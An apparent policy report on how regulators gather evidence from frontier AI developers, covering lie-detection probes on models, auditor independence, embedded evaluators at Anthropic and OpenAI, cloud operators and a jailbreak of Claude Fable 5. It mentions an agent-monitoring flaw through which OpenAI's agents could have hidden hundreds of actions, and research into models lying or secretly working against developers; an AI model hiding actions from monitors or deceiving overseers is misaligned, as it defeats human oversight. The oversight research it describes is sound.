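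The second task was to catch a developer who answers a question with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the model's final answers, the probes scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of questions or the amount of computing power. Access to the raw score behind each answer improved this result by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.06 for the last internal layer and 0.05 for the first. More questions helped only up to about 100 per model.

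The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The scores below are averages.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Lie detection worked slightly better with one internal layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A regulator looking for lies may therefore not need access to everything inside the model, and could offer to accept less when negotiating with a developer. How well extra transcripts make up for missing layers varies between models, though. With the reply text alone, the score ranged from 0.78 for one model to 0.91 for another, and more data could replace the missing layers for the weakest of the four models.

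Regulators can ask a model more questions instead of getting access to its internal activity when the evidence lies in its answers, for example when the Office wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions to ordinary users. More questions can't replace that access when the regulator suspects that the developer is faking the answers. If a developer shows that it can't safely open its model's internal activity, the regulator's decision could require it to allow questions at a much higher rate instead.

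The study doesn't settle how much access the AI Office needs. None of the three tasks measures dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the models in the first two had only five inputs. The researchers also had full access and the right answers when they trained the probes, and a regulator facing a refusal would have neither. With the most data and access, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more data or access sometimes lowered the score on those other kinds, so a regulator shouldn't treat a lie detector's result as proof.

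### Theft, trade secrets and the regulator's own security

Developers have good reason to fear deep access. A thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere without its safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. But most tests don't require the weights to leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let testers examine a model's internal activity remotely, as well as testing on the developer's premises. Some risk remains, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to each word. The regulator should therefore ask for a copy of the weights only when more limited access would not answer its question, or when it has reason to expect that the developer will interfere.

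The trade secrets objection is weaker against a public regulator than against a commercial tester, because a regulator doesn't sell a competing model. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose security fails. Charnock and colleagues worry more about testers who work for several developers and unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The AI Office's staff will also see several developers' models, and some will later want jobs in the industry. A waiting period before they can join a developer would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder.

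The Commission has done less to answer the fear that a regulator could itself become the weak point. When journalists asked in May how it would secure access to a powerful hacking model, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. AI Office officials had themselves complained in April that the Office was understaffed, according to LaCasse. For ordinary access, though, one more user adds little. In June Anthropic extended Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 150 more (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Suppose that each of the 200 has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in during a year. The chance that at least one does so is

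1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18

If a regulator ten times as careless joins them, it rises to

1 − (0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.99) = 0.19

This reasoning fails for the weights or for a version without safeguards, because far fewer people outside the developer would have them. A regulator with such access to several developers' models would also be a more attractive target than any one of their customers.

Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries have long used to let inspectors in safely, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, background checks, secure reading rooms and records of every action. Some of these make the regulator dependent on the developer again. In a secure room at the developer's office, for example, the developer's staff maintain the machines and can see who comes and goes. Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer that hide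 data and calculations from the machine's owner. They could one day allow testing without the regulator and developer having to trust each other, but they are still too cumbersome for routine use on large models.

Developers could also use security requirements to delay testing. Anthropic requires every organisation in its Mythos programme to meet its security requirements before getting access. That is reasonable for customers, but the same rule would let a developer under investigation decide when its investigator is ready. The AI Office could avoid this by having an outside body check its own security before any case opens, and by publishing the standard it meets. It will need its own test environments for that. A developer that still objected would have to explain to a court what was missing.

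## Relying on outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Even with full access to a model, a regulator needs people who can design good tests. Testing also won't reveal breaches in how a company works, such as managers launching a model before the safety results are in. Outside auditors can help with both problems by checking a developer's practices or claims against a standard. Embedded evaluators do similar work from inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

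### What auditors can find, and how developers can block them

Outsiders can find flaws that developers have missed, as two pilots in 2026 showed. In March, an employee of METR, an American testing nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents it runs internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that they found a flaw OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. An information request would not have revealed these flaws, because the companies didn't know about them.

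However, both companies had invited these evaluators. A developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor can see and can end the contract, so it rarely has to refuse anything openly. It can pick the most agreeable candidate, leave its weakest area out of the scope, or hand over records late. When researchers from METR and Redwood visited OpenAI three times to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They praised the access they eventually received, so the delay may not have been deliberate.

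Developers keep this control even when someone else pays the evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer sets the terms whether it hires the evaluator or only gives it access.

The word "independent" can mean very little. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations since the launch of GPT-4. METR worked on that model, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited". It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. A regulator should read an auditor's contract before relying on the audit.

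### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to submit a yearly report by a private auditor whom the factory chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the others in the old one.

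The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same factories, and the auditors knew this would happen.
- In the second year, part of the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

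Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a factory in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of the others. This modest improvement came from changing how auditors worked, without any change to the pollution limits.

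The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the new system got all of them together. A regulator that copies only the central pool may not see the same effect. The reduction in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish factories, including by closing them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its audit rules.

### What carries over to AI

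Like Gujarat's auditors, auditors of AI companies have a reason to please the clients who pay them, but payment is only part of the problem. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Yet it and Redwood acknowledged that, as they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident, they were influenced by a concern that a harsh report might deter developers from bringing in outside evaluators after future incidents. Both stand by their findings. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not have removed this pressure, because METR and Redwood feared losing access.

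Access was less of a problem in Gujarat, where the law required factories to submit audits and auditors could measure smoke with standard equipment. An AI evaluator needs the developer to open internal systems, explain them and supply the computing power to test them. A regulator that pays the auditor therefore has to guarantee access too. In the EU, it could do so through the Commission's power to demand access.

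Gujarat also had a numerical limit, so two honest auditors measuring the same chimney would get similar results. AI auditors lack standard tools, metrics and documentation (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Two honest teams may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so disagreement is weak evidence that either lied. Repeat checks will work best on narrow factual claims, such as whether a monitoring system was running on a certain date or how often a model failed a specified test.

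The small number of AI developers also makes random repeat checks weaker. Suppose that the regulator repeats one in five of an auditor's reports, and that it always spots a false report when it repeats the work. An auditor who falsifies ten factory reports gets caught with a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

An AI auditor who writes one false report has only a 20% chance of being caught. The regulator can restore the deterrent by rechecking some of the findings in every report.

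Randomly assigning evaluators is also harder, because few are qualified and the same ones would keep returning to the same developers. It would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. An expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on monitoring software, so the regulator could draw at random from those qualified for each task.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

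In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closer to that promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds the design partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the design when there is a strong enough reason.

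In November, OpenAI signed agreements with three evaluators, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside models. The table summarises what each agreement covers.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with redactions in narrow categories |
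| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Its findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Its findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
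| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. For a regulator, this is probably the most important omission. Goodfire's work is more like consultancy than an audit. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but was given a single training run to assess, and a second assessment depends on agreement about its scope.

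OpenAI also limits contact with its staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report something without their employer knowing would do better to use a regulator's anonymous channel. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for such work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

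#### Publication, redaction and delay

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the talks covered measures such as having staff observe the evaluators at work.

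Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what the company removed. An earlier example is METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), which discusses five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and judged that publishing the passages would not have helped the public much. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR can tell them if Anthropic removes inconvenient evidence.

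These terms don't cover all of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in this tier. A regulator should be wary of citing a favourable report from this tier, because the public may never see an unfavourable one.

OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a useful protection, though the public learns much less from it than it would from the finding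 itself.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also allows the company to ask for publication delays. For enforcement, a delay can matter more than a redaction, because a report that arrives three months after a launch can't inform a decision to stop the launch. A fixed maximum delay would solve most of this problem.

The two nonprofits' summer pilot at OpenAI shows how much publication terms can keep from the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI redacted. The AI Office can't require METR or Redwood to provide information, but it could demand OpenAI's copy if it needs the report to judge compliance. Regulators should routinely ask developers for the unredacted versions of outside reports, though developers may respond by asking evaluators to put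 less in writing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in the week it announced the four agreements, which gives the company another reason for caution.

#### Payment and termination

Anthropic pays some of its evaluators but not others. METR uses its own funding. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with AI companies. Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from a pool or from governments.

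Independent funding doesn't settle every doubt about an assessor's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, but a company that might be for sale has reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

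Press reports on these arrangements mention no limit on the developers' right to end them. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, but he or a successor could reverse that. OpenAI can decline to renew its arrangements, since Apollo's project lasts four months and Transluce's first assessment six weeks. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the regulator and have a legal right to be there.

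Employees who help evaluators may also lose their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz reports that the official reason was inappropriately sharing information with an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell the four new assessors.

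### Proposals for a better system

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a market of private auditors with four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

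To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. An audit's conclusions would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

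Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators have the same continuous access as employees who do similar work, and that detailed public reports be published at least every quarter. A developer would have to give a specific reason for denying any request, which would produce a record of refusals that a regulator could use. Kalkar and colleagues focus on independent verification organisations, bodies that a government or an institution it recognises would license to check AI systems. They want to separate the company that pays from the organisation that evaluates.

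The proposals differ on what an auditor should examine. Brundage and colleagues want to audit the whole company, because harm can come from a model that is never released or from managers' poor decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version and use of a system, so a good result for a chatbot that drafts emails would not apply to the same model when it screens job applicants. A company-wide audit better fits the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which concern how the developer assesses and reduces risks. The narrower approach suits a regulator of hiring or medical software.

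Charnock and colleagues think embedding evaluators with the developer allows deeper work and keeps sensitive information on its premises. Kalkar and colleagues see embedding as an early sign of capture, because evaluators come to work on the developer's terms and for its purposes. The OpenAI arrangement supports the worry about terms, but the vulnerabilities found in the two pilots would have been hard to find from outside. A regulator could keep the benefits of embedding while setting the terms itself.

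For enforcement, the most important disagreement is about when the government hears of a problem. Brundage and colleagues would share full reports with regulators "in some cases". Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board first, and to a government body only when other mechanisms have failed. This order gives the developer a fair chance to correct its mistakes, but could also give it time to prepare its defence. An evaluator that suspects the developer has lied to the regulator should be free to go straight to the regulator.

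### Independent experts under the EU's rules

The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to test a general-purpose model when it evaluates one, so it can avoid the developer's control over auditors. Articles 3 and 4 of the Commission's July 2026 procedural rules set out how this works.

Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission. The expert must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, and have adequate security.

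Under the 12-month check, the Commission has to take past contracts into account but doesn't have to exclude anyone because of them. It needs this discretion because the most experienced evaluators have worked with developers, and excluding them all would leave few experienced candidates. But if it ignored these contracts, an evaluator could end up examining a developer that had paid them for advice. A contract with OpenAI counts even when the Commission is testing a Google model. If Apollo's four-month project ended in spring 2027, it would remain relevant until at least spring 2028.

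The rules don't impose a waiting period after an appointment ends, so an expert could test a developer's model in June and accept a contract from that developer in July. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of the largest online platforms to promise not to sell related services to the platform they audited for 12 months after the audit. The Commission could add a similar condition to its contracts with experts.

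The Commission normally selects experts through a public call based on published criteria. It can use the call to build a standing list and then appoint people from it without another selection. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. The list is useful if an expert withdraws during a case, provided the people on it are available and have passed the security checks.

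Developers can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if they think an expert fails to meet the criteria. They can't veto the appointment, and the rules don't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The clause on observations refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 3. This is probably a drafting error, but the Commission should correct it before a developer's lawyers rely on it.

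The Commission can fine a developer that denies access to experts appointed this way, an advantage METR lacks at Anthropic. The experts still depend on the developer's staff to give them access to the model, and on their own governments to let them take part.

### Audits required by American governments

Six companies promised the White House that they would have outside auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors are in the same position as the internal safety teams, and the first may sign contracts before the January standards set out what they should check. The one-page accord behind these promises doesn't explain how independent reviews should work. OpenAI has said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts such assessments as the promised audit, a company could satisfy the accord without anyone checking whether it follows its own safety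 rules.

Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official recognition as verifiers by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers to use them. A state that combined the two would have mandatory audits by approved auditors. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would come close to this by requiring an assessment every six months from organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

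### Choosing the terms of an audit

A legislator can change who controls the audit by writing different terms into the law. The main choices are these:

- **Who selects the auditor.** If the regulator selects, the developer can't shop for a lenient one. But the regulator has to know enough to choose well, and a bad match could waste months. It could offer the developer three qualified candidates and let it reject one without giving reasons. Developers would keep some protection against a rival's former adviser, but couldn't steer the choice very far.

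- **Who pays.** Developers could pay into a pool from which the regulator pays fixed fees, as in Gujarat. This breaks the link between a favourable report and the next contract. It also needs a law to collect the money, and a fixed fee may encourage quick, superficial work unless someone repeats part of it. With only a few large developers paying in, the levy must not depend on their goodwill, or they could threaten to cut it. Britain's financial regulators use a simpler method, because they can appoint an expert to review a bank and make that bank pay.

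- **Whether the auditor must report to the regulator.** A duty to report means that neither a redaction nor a delay can keep serious findings from the regulator. The cost is that employees may be less open with auditors, and companies may stop inviting outsiders where the law doesn't require it. American securities law offers a compromise. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must tell the company's board if managers don't deal with it, and must go to the authorities if the board then fails to do so. An AI law could limit the duty to grave dangers, false statements to the regulator and obstruction of the audit.

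- **What happens when an audit ends early.** American listed companies have four business days to report a change of auditor, along with any recent disagreements, and the former auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule would cost AI developers almost nothing and would turn a dismissal into a warning to the regulator. It should also cover contracts that a developer doesn't renew and cuts to an auditor's scope, since otherwise a developer would simply use short contracts. Auditors who want future clients may still write bland letters, so the regulator should interview them too.

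- **Whether a replacement is ready.** A replacement who has already passed security checks and agreed to standard terms could start within days instead of months. Keeping one available costs money, and an expert who never works on the developer's systems will need time to learn them. The regulator can shorten this by requiring the first auditor to hand over its working papers, with a copy stored where the developer can't delete it. At least one replacement should come from a different country from the first auditor, so that the same government can't stop both.

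## Relying on cloud operators and chip makers

A developer can replace its auditor, but it can't train or serve a large model without computers. When it rents them, the cloud operator knows who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, and can switch them off. If the developer won't cooperate, a regulator can therefore ask the operator to provide evidence or end the service.

### Four roles for a cloud operator

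Heim and colleagues propose that cloud operators secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. These duties would cover only customers with enough chips to build or run the most advanced models. They also assess how well operators could perform each role in 2024.

| Role | What the operator does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guards buildings, keeps customers' work separate, runs firewalls | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state hackers |
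| Keeping records | Stores data on customers and their use of chips | High, because operators already do this for billing |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job it runs and how much computing it uses | Likely for all three, but not for the code or data inside a job |
| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off a customer's computing | High for whole accounts, but not for one particular model |

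Security matters for enforcement because no regulator can switch off a stolen copy of a model. The cloud operator protects the machines, but the developer decides which of its staff can log in, so the operator can do little about a dishonest employee at the developer.

After an incident, a cloud operator's records could show which company rented the machines involved. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see summary figures on request, while detailed records stay with the operator until they are needed for an investigation or court case. The law would have to set how long operators must keep the records, since they may otherwise delete them once the customer has paid.

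Identity checks start with what operators already know about customers, such as names, bank details and login locations, but customers can fake much of this. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues recommend the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include finding out who ultimately owns the company. Few customers rent enough chips to need such checks, so the cost should be modest.

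Counting computing use is simpler, because the operator only needs to know how many chips a customer had and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days (2.59 million seconds), and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. The most it could have done is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 million = 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Cloud operators can use billing data to estimate whether a customer could have passed that threshold. For example, a customer that rented 20,000 chips for a month, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at 40% this customer could have passed the threshold twice over. A customer with 2,000 of the same chips could not have passed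 it in that month. Customers can hardly falsify billing data, but it doesn't show whether they ran one large job or many small ones.

An operator can tell large training runs from other jobs by how the chips behave. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, and they exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software classified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that the error rate may still be too high. If 20 of an operator's 10,000 jobs were large training runs, software that was wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 499 other jobs. The operator would have to filter by size first and ask customers about the jobs that remained.

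The operator could also require customers to declare what they are doing, check this against its own data, and report any mismatch to the regulator. It could refuse to supply a very large cluster until the customer proved that it had notified the government. These measures would give regulators an independent check on developers' declarations, which they now lack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no technical means of verifying them.

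Enforcement can range from slowing a computing job to closing the customer's account. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, since a regulator may have other evidence for cutting off a customer, or may prefer a fine. Separating them also means the operator doesn't have to judge its own customer.

### What has become law

Little of this is law, and the parts that are law serve a different purpose. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, according to the law firm Blank Rome, would require American cloud operators and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities and report foreigners known to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict certain foreigners' access to cloud services.

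The Commerce Department's proposed rule on cloud customers was meant to implement two presidential orders, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by the identity-checking company VOVE ID, still treated it as unfinished in 2026. Even a final rule would not help a safety regulator much, because its checks and reports concern foreign customers and would miss an American developer training in an American data centre.

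Export law has a similar gap. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing services as exports, so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips it can't buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate's banking committee. It was still a bill on 17 November, when Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had warned customers about it.

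The gap affects models as well as chips. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export, although the June order against Anthropic seems to have assumed that it does.

Two narrower measures are in force. Since January 2026, applicants for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China have had to meet conditions that include identity checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Kasanmascheff adds in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a data centre can need a licence if it starts using its existing chips to serve such a customer.

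Congress may go further in its annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in early December, with provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

These measures all depend on the customer's country, not on whether it has tested its model or told the truth about it. A safety regulator could use the same identity checks and usage records but would need its own legal right to them. The EU's AI Act doesn't provide one for large training runs, because it requires the developer to notify the Commission but doesn't require the cloud operator to confirm what the developer says.

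### How developers can get round the operator

A developer that wants to hide a large computing job can split it. Ansari repeats a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open-weight model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. If they had spread these jobs over several cloud operators, each operator would have seen only a few small ones. Requiring all operators to report each large customer's total computing use to one public body would address this, but that body would then hold a lot of commercially sensitive data.

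Under the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, a developer with its own data centres would be reporting on itself, so the regulator needs someone else to confirm the figures. The electricity supplier is one candidate, since it has no reason to know or care which model the customer is training. Ansari considers power monitoring usable now, but only for rough detection. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a large data centre. Today's biggest training runs use far more, but power data alone can't distinguish them from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

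Customers can also move abroad. Chinese AI companies may have obtained advanced chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In May the Commerce Department said in guidance that the licence requirement had covered such subsidiaries since 2023. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance also let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had, but did not define the term. The rule had evidently left both buyers and operators unsure what it covered.

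Cloud operators have the least influence over open-weight models. In a second paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing models while people use them, and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. But the ratings are for models on large commercial services, and the methods are less effective when someone runs a model locally. Users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by retraining it. A cloud operator could still cut off a user who did this on its machines, if it found out.

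Training may become harder to trace too. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (another word for weights) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The leading models are far larger, but if the method improves, regulators may have no single operator to approach.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and informant

The operator may also have its own reasons to help or harm a developer. Amazon's part in the June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how hard these motives are to separate. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its Claude models, but it also competes with Anthropic by developing its own models.

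On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use with added safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way round these safeguards, a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also called. By Friday evening the government had imposed the order.

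Amazon's several roles helped the government in at least two ways. Amazon had skilled people testing the model within days of release, when a public body might still have been negotiating access. Its warning was also more believable because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. David Sacks, defending the order, called the source a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government.

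The same roles made it hard to judge how much weight to give the warning. An investor has reason to play down a fault, and a competitor has reason to exaggerate it. Nothing in the public accounts shows that Amazon did either, and Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy stressed his concern about all the leading models, including those from other companies. But officials had no declaration of interests and no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

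The severity of this jailbreak remains in dispute. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including some from competitors, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from security experts that made a similar argument. Sacks, however, as quoted by Rozenshtein, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

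The government's own evaluator could probably have tested the jailbreak on a few other commercially available models in a day or two, and the results would have done much to settle this. A regulator that receives a warning from a cloud operator should ask for it in writing, along with a disclosure of the operator's financial interests in the developer and its competitors, and have someone else repeat the test. If the danger seems too urgent to wait, the regulator can impose a short restriction that lapses unless the repeat test confirms the finding.

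Amazon had no legal duty to tell the government anything. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government learned of the jailbreak because a call about another subject happened to be scheduled. Another operator might have told only the developer, and then nobody outside the two companies would have known. A duty to report serious findings would make disclosure depend less on luck. It would also protect operators from accusations of "snitching", which Amazon's own employees joked about.

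After the order, Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government, but Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and with partners including Amazon. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are sensible and would have helped in June. But companies that invest in developers, sell their models and compete with them would be writing the standard for when a government should worry. A regulator could start from the draft and set the thresholds itself.

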